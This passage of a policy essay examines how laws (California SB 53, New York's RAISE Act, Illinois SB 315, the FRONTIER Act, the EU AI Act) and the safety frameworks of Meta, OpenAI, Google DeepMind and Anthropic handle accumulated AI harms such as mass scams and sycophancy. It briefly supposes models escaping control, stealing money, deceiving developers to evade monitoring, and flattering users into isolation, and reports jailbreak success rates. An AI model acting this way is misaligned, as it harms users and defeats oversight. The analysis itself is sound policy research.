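Li and colleagues argue that developers can't always avoid the problem of counting harms by testing a model's answers and removing the harmful ones, because the harm may lie in the sequence of answers. They use the term *trajectory neglect* for when safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use by concentrating on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents.

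Their example is a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer who looked at any one reply would find nothing to remove. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the person accepts, and tailors its reassurance to them. The person finds it increasingly hard to consider that a friend may just have had a bad day.

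This damage is hard to measure partly because some biases show up only across many answers. Suppose an assistant should side with its user in about half of a set of evenly balanced disputes. Siding with the user once is acceptable, so a test of one answer can't reveal a bias. But an unbiased assistant would side with the user 60 or more times out of 100 only about 3% of the time, so a tester who finds that result has evidence of bias.

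An assistant's memory of earlier sessions may change its replies, and those replies may change what the user asks next. A tester who asks each question in a fresh conversation will miss both effects, however many answers they test. Li and colleagues suggest tests that vary the order in which a user discloses information, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Grading only the last answer in a long conversation also reveals little. Simulated users can show how the assistant behaves over time, but they can't show that a real person became isolated or dependent.

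Evidence from real people is limited. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a *sycophantic* AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, affected where people sought advice and left them less satisfied with human company. A four-week study of chatbot use found that the kinds of conversation researchers assigned had no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people used it more. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

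These studies show why a developer who finds no problems in a set of single answers can't infer that sustained use is safe. They don't establish that sustained use is harmful in general. Li and colleagues accept that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so they would demand more evidence for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

Monitoring real conversations for harmful patterns intrudes on users' privacy. To notice an assistant gradually turning someone against their friends, a company has to keep and examine months of that person's private messages. Li and colleagues recommend consent, limited storage and controls that let users inspect what the assistant remembers. But a company that keeps less history can detect fewer slow changes.

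## Do the laws on advanced AI count harm that builds up?

American laws on advanced AI mostly leave out harm that builds up, because they measure damage one incident at a time. European laws can cover it, but they give companies a lot of freedom to decide whether a particular harm counts and how precisely to estimate it.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law written for the most advanced AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, but the framework only has to deal with "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, a catastrophic risk meets all of these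 conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy, damage or take more than $1 billion in property.
- The harm would arise "from a single incident".
- In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

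In California's law, theft includes "theft by false pretense", a form of fraud, so the law covers some scams, but only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal has a model write scam letters and then sends them personally, the scam falls outside the definition, no matter how much money it brings in.

Property can be tangible or intangible, which should cover money in a bank account. It doesn't include a fall in the value of a company's shares. Lost trust and reviewers' wasted hours aren't property either, so most damage to the information environment wouldn't count even if a regulator could group it into one incident. The law firm Goodwin reads SB 53 as a law about catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

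The definition also leaves out information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Under this marginal-risk test, a scam script that is already on a public website doesn't add to the developer's catastrophic risk if a model merely repeats it.

Small losses can still add up within one incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and took $2,000 from each of 600,000 bank accounts in a weekend, the loss would be $1.2 billion, and the thefts would probably count as one incident because they all followed from the escape. It is hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins, and SB 53 doesn't define "incident".

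### Three cases under California's law

In each of these three hypothetical cases, small harms add up to more than $1 billion. In the first, a thousand unconnected gangs use AI to help them run a total of a million scams in a year, each costing the victim $2,000. In the second, one criminal has AI agents run the same million scams on their own. In the third, 50 criminal groups exploit one flaw in a widely used program to break into 10,000 companies, costing each company $150,000.

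| Case | Total | Conduct on the list? | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected scams | $2 billion | No, because people run them | No |
| One automated campaign | $2 billion | Yes, if nobody meaningfully oversees the agents | Unclear |
| One flaw, 50 groups | $1.5 billion | Only if models attack without oversight | Probably not |

SB 53 does not cover the unconnected scams, because they are not a single incident on any natural reading and because people run them. To cover them, lawmakers would have to change the condition about human oversight as well as replace "a single incident" with "one or more incidents".

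The automated campaign is a much harder case. A court would first have to decide whether the criminal's involvement amounts to meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision". Someone who starts the agents and disappears is probably not supervising them, but someone who checks the takings every evening and tells the agents which victims to pursue probably is. Oddly, a campaign can therefore fall outside the definition because the criminal manages it more closely, even though the victims lose just as much.

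The court would then have to decide whether a million thefts over a year are one incident. The Attorney General could point to the single criminal, plan and model, and to SB 53's provision that courts should construe it liberally to serve its purposes. The developer could reply that the word "single" must exclude something, and that a million payments by different people on different days are an obvious candidate for exclusion. The developer could add that SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, so lawmakers knew how to include a series when they wanted to. A campaign that lasted a weekend would be more likely to count as one incident than one that lasted a year.

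The shared flaw probably doesn't make the attacks a single incident under SB 53, because the law defines an incident by what a model does. A mistake in ordinary software isn't something a model does, even if every attack depends on it. If each of the 50 groups ran its own agents, there would be at least 50 incidents, with an average loss of $30 million. The attacks might count as one incident if a single model found the flaw, wrote a program that spread by itself and released it without human oversight, since all 10,000 break-ins would then follow from one act.

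Real campaigns have been much smaller than these. The hacker who used AI agents to target 1,200 websites in September 2026 got into about 100 companies. At $150,000 each, the damage would be $15 million, or 1.5% of the threshold. The campaign would not have counted as catastrophic even if all the intrusions were treated as a "single incident".

SB 53's single-incident condition seems to apply to deaths as well as property damage, and Goodwin reads it that way. But the law has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so a lawyer could argue that the phrase applies only to property damage. A foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to 51 deaths would then be enough, even if the deaths were years apart and involved no weapon, crime or escape. Bad medical advice from a chatbot might qualify. However, this reading would make the list of conduct irrelevant to deaths, even though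 biological weapons are on that list mainly because they kill people.

### What developers must report in California

SB 53 has a separate definition of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
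- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

When a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, one resulting injury is enough to require a report, but financial loss alone is not. If a model escaped and stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report the loss. That would depend on whether the model had also deceived the developer, and on what it means for a catastrophic risk to "materialise". A court could require actual harm above $1 billion, or accept a smaller loss from an incident that could easily have become that large.

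SB 53 uses a slightly different definition of a critical safety incident in its protections for employees who report safety problems. Under that definition, property damage is enough when somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, but still not when a developer loses control of a model. A theft of weights that causes only property damage can therefore be a critical safety incident in one part of SB 53 and not in another.

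Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 covered more incidents. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. This makes patterns harder to see, because a developer may lose control of a model many times before anyone gets hurt. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

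From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish "aggregated information" about critical safety incidents every year, but this covers only incidents that each qualify separately. If models stole $50,000 from each of 30,000 people in unconnected incidents, the annual report might include none of the $1.5 billion in losses.

The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. This review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to take up that definition's single-incident condition on its own initiative.

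### New York and Illinois copy the condition

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it used a different term, "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. They brought the Act into line with California's law, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

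New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which lowers the number of deaths required. Like California's, the definition covers only harm "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York may be able to clarify that condition more easily. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make rules. The department might, for example, issue a rule on when an automated campaign counts as one incident, but it couldn't remove the word "single" from the Act.

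Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company has carried out the assessments it promised, but the audit gives the company no reason to assess the total harm from small frauds if it never promised to do so.

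Three states' laws use nearly the same words, so a clear court decision in one state could influence the others. But no state's courts have to follow another's reading, so they could disagree, and the same automated campaign might count as one incident in California and a million in New York.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace all three. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

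The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, along with the condition that the harm come from a single incident. It adds a comma missing from California's law, which makes it clearer that this condition applies to deaths as well as property. It also extends the list of covered conduct to include help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available. The federal bill could therefore cover help with hacking even when a person stays in charge of the attack, which California's law doesn't. The damage from that one incident would still have to exceed $1 billion.

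The bill's reporting rules would cover more small events than California's. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one was hurt. A federal official could notice that developers had lost control of models 40 times in a year, even if none of these cases did any damage. Such a count, which California's law doesn't provide, would measure warning signs rather than total harm.

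The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison includes small benefits but leaves out small harms. Suppose a model saves each of 100 million users $20 a year, a benefit of $2 billion, but also adds $3 billion a year in small frauds. Although the model does $1 billion more harm than good, the organisation would weigh the $2 billion benefit against catastrophic risk and leave out the fraud losses.

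The bill's effect on state law could matter even more. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Under the bill, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. If "incident reporting" covers incidents of any size, a state couldn't require developers to count and report the small frauds they detect, and the federal government wouldn't require it either. A state could still do so if the term covers only reports connected with catastrophic risk.

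The bill would let states keep their generally applicable laws. The White House's own proposals would similarly let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A state could therefore still prosecute scammers, but a prosecutor deals with one defendant or gang at a time and doesn't need to know how much fraud AI causes overall.

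The Senate might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators there want a legal duty of care for AI companies, as well as federal power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In ordinary negligence law, a company can owe compensation for a small injury, so a duty of care could cover accumulated harm unless Congress limits it to catastrophes.

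### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk without a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm doesn't have to come from one incident. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

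This definition could include erosive harm. If AI caused millions of people to stop trusting true election news, that could count as a harm to society as a whole, even if nobody died and no property was damaged. California's definition would not cover it.

The requirement that a harm be specific to the most advanced models is a bigger obstacle than the size of the harm. Scammers can write convincing letters with small, old models, so a developer could argue that a million unconnected scams don't meet it. The AI Security Institute's tests would support that argument, because newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful to would-be fraudsters. The automated campaign would fit the definition more easily, because holding a million conversations without supervision takes a capable agent. The shared flaw might qualify too, if finding or exploiting it required an advanced model.

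The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must then assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level. The developer must consider the whole risk, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method for adding up small harms.

Incident reporting in the EU works case by case, as in California, but with a lower bar. Under the Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

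- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU rules, a single death is enough to require a report, even if the developer hasn't lost control of the model. If 300 people died in 300 separate incidents involving a covered model, its developer would have to report each incident it learned of, and the European Commission's AI Office could add up the deaths. In California, the developer might not have to report any of them.

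Financial losses are harder to classify because the Act doesn't specify how large a loss is "serious harm to property", and $2,000 may be minor to one person and ruinous to another. If a typical scam doesn't count as serious, a million of them may not produce a single report, because nothing in the definition combines them. The OECD's definition of an AI incident expressly includes a series of events, but the EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't.

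### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a model covered by these rules must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

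Two of these could include many small harms. The Code describes cyber offence in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and it includes making attacks easier for people with little skill. The break-ins to more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 were large-scale but not very sophisticated, since the attackers mostly guessed weak passwords. A developer could reasonably argue for or against assessing campaigns like that one.

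Harmful manipulation includes the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. This would cover an assistant that moved millions of voters slightly towards one party on someone's instructions. It might not cover an assistant that gradually isolated its users by agreeing with all their complaints about their friends, because the effect was neither intended nor strategic.

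Fraud isn't one of the four risks the Code names, so a signatory must consider it through the Code's process for identifying other risks. The signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then examines the nature and sources of each and decides whether it is systemic.

The Code lists features of a risk for companies to consider at this stage. Some fit accumulated harm well, such as growing with the model's reach or having compounding or cascading effects. Others fit sudden disasters better, such as harm that happens too fast for anyone to respond, or a few people or events causing disproportionate damage. Mass fraud clearly grows with reach, but it is usually slow enough for banks to respond, and it takes many criminals, so two careful companies could apply the same list and reach opposite conclusions about mass fraud.

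Once a company decides that a risk is systemic, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Of all the rules for AI developers, this one comes closest to requiring a total of the harm. But the estimate can be in words, so a company may describe the risk from fraud as "moderate" without estimating how much money people lose. It may also decide that fraud isn't a systemic risk and make no estimate.

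### Risk assessments by large platforms

The EU had already applied a similar idea to social media and online shops. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, public health, children, and physical and mental wellbeing.

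These assessments have no per-incident threshold because they cover the design and use of a whole service. A platform therefore has to assess a harmful pattern even if each post in it is harmless. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm its users. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

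The duty also applies when a platform adds an AI tool. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, after people used them to make sexualised pictures of others without consent. The Commission could consider the pictures together without first deciding whether any one of them met a severity threshold. The duty doesn't apply to companies that run neither a platform nor a search engine, which may include those that offer an AI model only through their own app or to other businesses.

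The quality of the assessments depends on the companies that write them. In another preliminary finding, in July 2025, the Commission said that the online marketplace Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products inaccurately. Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. After sending test shoppers to the site, the Commission concluded that customers were very likely to come across products, such as baby toys, that broke EU rules.

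Temu presumably had detailed records of its own sales and complaints. An AI developer often has less information, because it can see the messages its model writes for a scammer but not how much money the victims send. If a marketplace can assess the products on its own site poorly, an AI developer required to assess fraud that happens elsewhere could easily do worse, unless regulators check the evidence as well as the conclusion.

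### Who must estimate a total?

None of these laws requires anyone to calculate the total harm from small AI incidents, in money or injuries. The European laws come closest, because they require companies to judge the overall severity of some risks.

| Law or bill | Can separate small incidents count together? | Must anyone estimate the total? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | No | No |
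| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the risk is systemic | A signatory must estimate severity, but can do so in words |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, within one service | A platform must assess severity, but needn't give a figure |

Even in the EU, each company assesses only its own models or services. If a gang runs its scams with two companies' models and a social network, the three companies may each describe part of the problem, but none has to combine its part with the others'. The Commission is better placed to estimate the total harm because it sees assessments and incident reports from many companies, but these laws don't require it to do so.

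American developers are free to assess accumulated harm, and a company could describe how it does so in the framework that SB 53 requires. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. A court might decide that these fines don't apply to a promise about small frauds, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risk. Until a court rules that way, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to put the promise in a different document or not to make it.

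## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks assess the total?

None of the safety frameworks from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic requires an estimate of the total harm from a model's small misuses. Meta's frontier safety framework treats large-scale fraud as a possible catastrophe, and Meta has tested models for it. The other three frameworks don't list fraud, although some of their rules on cyberattacks and manipulation could cover other accumulated harm.

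### How developers choose which risks to include

The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as a layer of scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary risk management. It considers them especially valuable for risks with the four features introduced earlier: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility.

Marginal risk is hard to show for fraud, because a scam letter written by AI may be no more convincing than one written by a person, only cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of a letter from a dollar to a cent, a gang can send 100 times as many for the same money, but comparing two letters wouldn't reveal the increase.

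The Forum puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars but doesn't say that it has to come from one event, so accumulated harm could be severe enough to count. Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, which is already in that range. AI would need to have caused about 15% of those losses to account for $10 billion, and nobody knows whether it did.

It is easy to show that fraud is a credible harm, because it happens every day, but much harder to show this for erosive harm, because nobody can yet trace how a million slightly misleading answers would lead a society to stop trusting its newspapers.

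Velocity and irreversibility exclude the most, because a developer should have time to notice slow harm and respond to it after release.

The Forum's features are a guide, but OpenAI and Meta treat similar ones as requirements. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's, which are the same except that Meta doesn't list measurability separately.

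"Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people feel the severe harm immediately, or that there is no feasible way to repair it. Romance-baiting is not instantaneous, since a scammer may spend months on one victim, and it may not be irremediable either if banks can recover the money. A slow harm could still qualify if it were permanent, but a developer would have to establish that in advance. In the town where residents stop answering their phones, it might take years to learn whether they will ever start again.

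OpenAI's measurability requirement is a further obstacle to assessing damage to trust, because OpenAI must have a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. It can test whether a model finds software flaws, but no laboratory test predicts how much a model will weaken public trust over five years.

An outcome counts as "net new" if nobody could currently achieve it at that scale or cost without advanced AI, so even an old harm like fraud could qualify if AI cut its price to a hundredth. OpenAI suggests comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed baseline also guards against risk creep, because the comparison captures everything that successive models have added.

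OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gallup puts American scam losses at $68 billion a year, so AI would have to nearly quadruple them to add $200 billion a year. But OpenAI gives no period over which to count the damage. If AI added $20 billion a year, the total would reach $200 billion in a decade, and the definition leaves unclear whether that would count.

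### Meta's exception for fraud

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) lists three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. Two concern hacking, and the third, "Cyber 3", is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" caused by scaled-up fraud, extortion and scams.

In Meta's scenario, criminals use AI to automate work such as finding victims, writing to them, avoiding detection and moving the stolen money. This takes much less money or time than it would without frontier AI. Meta's two examples of capabilities that would make this possible are running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts, and laundering money through chains of accounts with little human help. Cyber 3 is a diffuse aggregate harm because no single victim has to lose a catastrophic amount.

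Meta (2025) had already included the outcome in its first framework, but it changed much of the wording in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Widespread economic damage" from fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from fraud, extortion and scams |
| Use of AI | Automates scams from end to end | Scales up scams by automating some or all of the work |
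| Point of comparison | Price of black-market services | Cost or time without frontier AI |
| Main standard for the model's role | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute" |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Release only with sufficient safeguards |

The new standard suits fraud much better, because a model contributes substantially to a scam if it is a material factor in it. A model uniquely enables a scam only if the scam couldn't happen without it, which is rarely true because a gang can nearly always switch to another company's model.

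Meta used to say it would not release a high-risk model, but now says it may release one after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The practical difference may be small, because the 2025 framework also called for reducing high risk to moderate.

"Widespread" described how many people lost money, while "significant" describes how much they lost. Meta has never attached a number to either word, so a reader can't tell whether $100 million in extra scam losses would count as catastrophic or whether it would take $100 billion.

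It is also unclear how Cyber 3 meets Meta's own criteria. Meta says the framework is for risks that meet all four, and that it uses other safety processes for catastrophic harms that "unfold gradually" or can be partly repaired. Fraud losses usually build up gradually, and victims sometimes get money back.

Meta doesn't explain the apparent contradiction, but it could argue that stolen money is usually lost permanently. Gallup found that victims recovered at least some of their money in only about a third of scams. Cyber 3 would then count as irremediable even though it isn't instantaneous. Other slow harms would also qualify if most of their damage were permanent.

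Meta's framework also mentions an erosive harm. Its list of possible catastrophes that need more research includes people relying on AI to supervise other AI until they lose the skill to do it themselves, which Meta says can happen gradually. Meta considers its methods for assessing such outcomes too immature to include these outcomes in the framework proper, so no release decision depends on them yet.

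### How Meta tests for it

Meta publishes a threshold for the two hacking outcomes. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" without further testing. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta must test it on harder, more realistic attacks.

For Cyber 3, Meta studies how scammers work, identifies what limits them most and asks whether AI could remove those limits. It then designs a test for each relevant capability and decides what score would indicate high risk. This is a sensible start because writing messages faster won't help a gang that can't launder any more money. But Meta hasn't published the threshold scores, so outsiders can't check its decisions against them.

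Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes how the company applied the procedure to a new model. Meta hired Charlemagne Labs to analyse the costs and working methods of major kinds of scam, including romance-baiting and targeted phishing. The firm concluded that AI could help scammers most with tasks other than conversation, such as hacking and gathering information about victims.

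Charlemagne Labs also built a test of conversation, since few existing tests covered conversation. In each of 852 scenarios, the model played a scammer who tried to get a victim to do something risky, such as click a link or install a program. Another model played the victim and was told to be sceptical. The scenarios combined seven kinds of scam with eight kinds of target, and each conversation lasted at most five turns.

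A judging model scored the scammer from 0 to 100 on believability, consistency and how long it remained plausible. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), which penalises a low score on any one of them more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 40 give about 63, compared with an ordinary average of 67.

Muse Spark scored 57.3, compared with 41.2 to 54.0 for four models that anyone can download. Meta judged that a lead this small wouldn't produce the "step change" in scammers' operations that Cyber 3 requires, so it didn't rate the model as high risk.

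Muse Spark's lead may not be real. A length limit cut off half the answers from Kimi K2.5, the best of the other models, so Kimi's score may be too low. Muse Spark was also tested with a newer version of the model that played both victim and judge.

Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark was no breakthrough in deceptive conversation seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the model would add to fraud. A five-turn conversation with a simulated victim can only help estimate a scam's chance of success, not the number of attempts or the size of the losses. Meta offers no way to convert a score of 57.3 into successful scams or dollars. The cybersecurity tests listed in its report don't include moving stolen money or managing thousands of fake accounts, the framework's two examples of Cyber 3 capabilities.

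The baseline in Meta's framework is what scammers could do without frontier AI, but the published scores compare Muse Spark with models already on the market. If every developer did the same, nobody would find a step change as long as each new model was only slightly more useful to scammers than the last. Charlemagne Labs' cost analysis may have used a different comparison, but Meta's account of it gives no figures for costs or losses.

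The Meta AI assistant does surround Muse Spark with extra safeguards, which cut the model's compliance with requests to act as a scammer from 68.8% to 0.4% or less. But those requests weren't disguised. In a separate test of other forbidden requests, an automated attacker that kept adapting its approach got Muse Spark to comply 44.6% of the time, so a persistent scammer might succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

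In July, Meta repeated the scam test on an updated model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the new model scored 5.1, while competitors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 1.2 and 13.7. The new score is less than a tenth of the April score. Meta left the April score out of its comparison and didn't explain the difference, so the two scores are probably not on the same scale, and the drop doesn't show how much Muse Spark's deceptiveness changed.

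The updated model was riskier in another way, because Meta also offered it to outside developers, who could build it into their own tools. Meta couldn't rule out that the model posed a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, but judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It reported the scam test without giving a separate verdict on Cyber 3. The safeguards included monitoring users' activity for long-term patterns. This could reveal a scammer whose individual requests all look harmless, but Meta doesn't describe using it to estimate total harm.

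### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks that define disaster differently. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the risks the company itself considers most severe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with laws such as California's SB 53 and with the EU's Code of Practice. When OpenAI (2026) published the second framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

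The million scams that cost $2 billion in a year would meet neither numerical threshold. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the damage to come from one incident, but $2 billion is about 1% of the $200 billion or more that it defines as severe. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of $1 billion, but it applies to losses "arising from a single incident".

OpenAI defines systemic risk in the newer document as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, "including" the risk of such an incident. The word "including" suggests that other severe harms could count, but fraud isn't one of the four categories the document covers, which are the same four that the EU's Code names. A model that stole money on its own initiative could fall under loss of control, but a person using a model to run scams wouldn't.

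OpenAI comes closest to recognising accumulated harm in its rules on hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. OpenAI is concerned that this could greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Because of this concern about the total, OpenAI must put strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

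But OpenAI judges the capability by what one model can do, not by how many people it could harm. A model qualifies if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. A model that only helped criminals guess the passwords of thousands of small firms might not qualify.

The newer framework divides cyber capability into three tiers, and the lowest includes help with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" by known methods. The attackers who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 relied on weak passwords, so the help they received seems to belong in the lowest tier. One could also argue for the second tier, which covers models that let small groups automate and scale up existing attacks, because AWS judged that the campaign would once have needed a much larger team. The number of victims alone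 doesn't move a model to a higher tier.

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had "Critical" cyber capability, the most dangerous level in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. The framework can therefore affect important decisions, but the decision about Astra concerned the best-defended targets rather than the number of poorly defended ones.

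OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions make sense for a single decision, but total risk could still grow gradually if several companies each make such a change.

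OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It said many of them needed society-wide solutions, and it kept other controls, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the EU's Code, covers harmful manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It has set no tiers for manipulation and is still working out how to assess it, whereas it already estimates the probability and severity of harm for the framework's other three categories.

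OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use its models works better against influence campaigns than testing the models before release. The evidence on such campaigns partly supports this. The Iranian campaign succeeded because editors accepted its articles, which no test of the model would have predicted. But nobody can assess the total without adding up what monitoring finds, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to do that.

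### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The category covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result. This could include accumulated harm, because expected harm grows with the number of conversations. For example, if a model talked thousands of people into handing over their savings, Google DeepMind could count the total harm if it regarded personal finance as high-stakes.

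But the threshold is still a level of capability, so two equally persuasive models would get the same rating even if one had a thousand users and the other a billion. For ordinary scams, the "observe and mitigate" strategy that Shah and colleagues recommend would leave most of the work until after release.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy to require regular risk reports that cover its models together. In principle, these reports could reveal harm that is spread across several models, each of which does little damage alone. But the policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, so a risk report can be complete without estimating how much scammers stole using Anthropic's models.

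The four companies' frameworks compare as follows.

| Framework | Names an accumulated harm? | Sets a number for the total? | Tests for it? | Ties a decision to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, large-scale fraud | No | Partly, through simulated scam conversations | Yes, high risk requires safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Partly, a greater volume of cyberattacks | No | Tests hacking ability, not the number of victims | Yes, for hacking ability |
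| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Partly, larger-scale cyberattacks and manipulation | Only for a single incident | Tests hacking ability; no tiers for manipulation | Yes for hacking, unclear for manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | Partly, manipulation | No | Tests persuasive ability | Yes, for persuasive ability |
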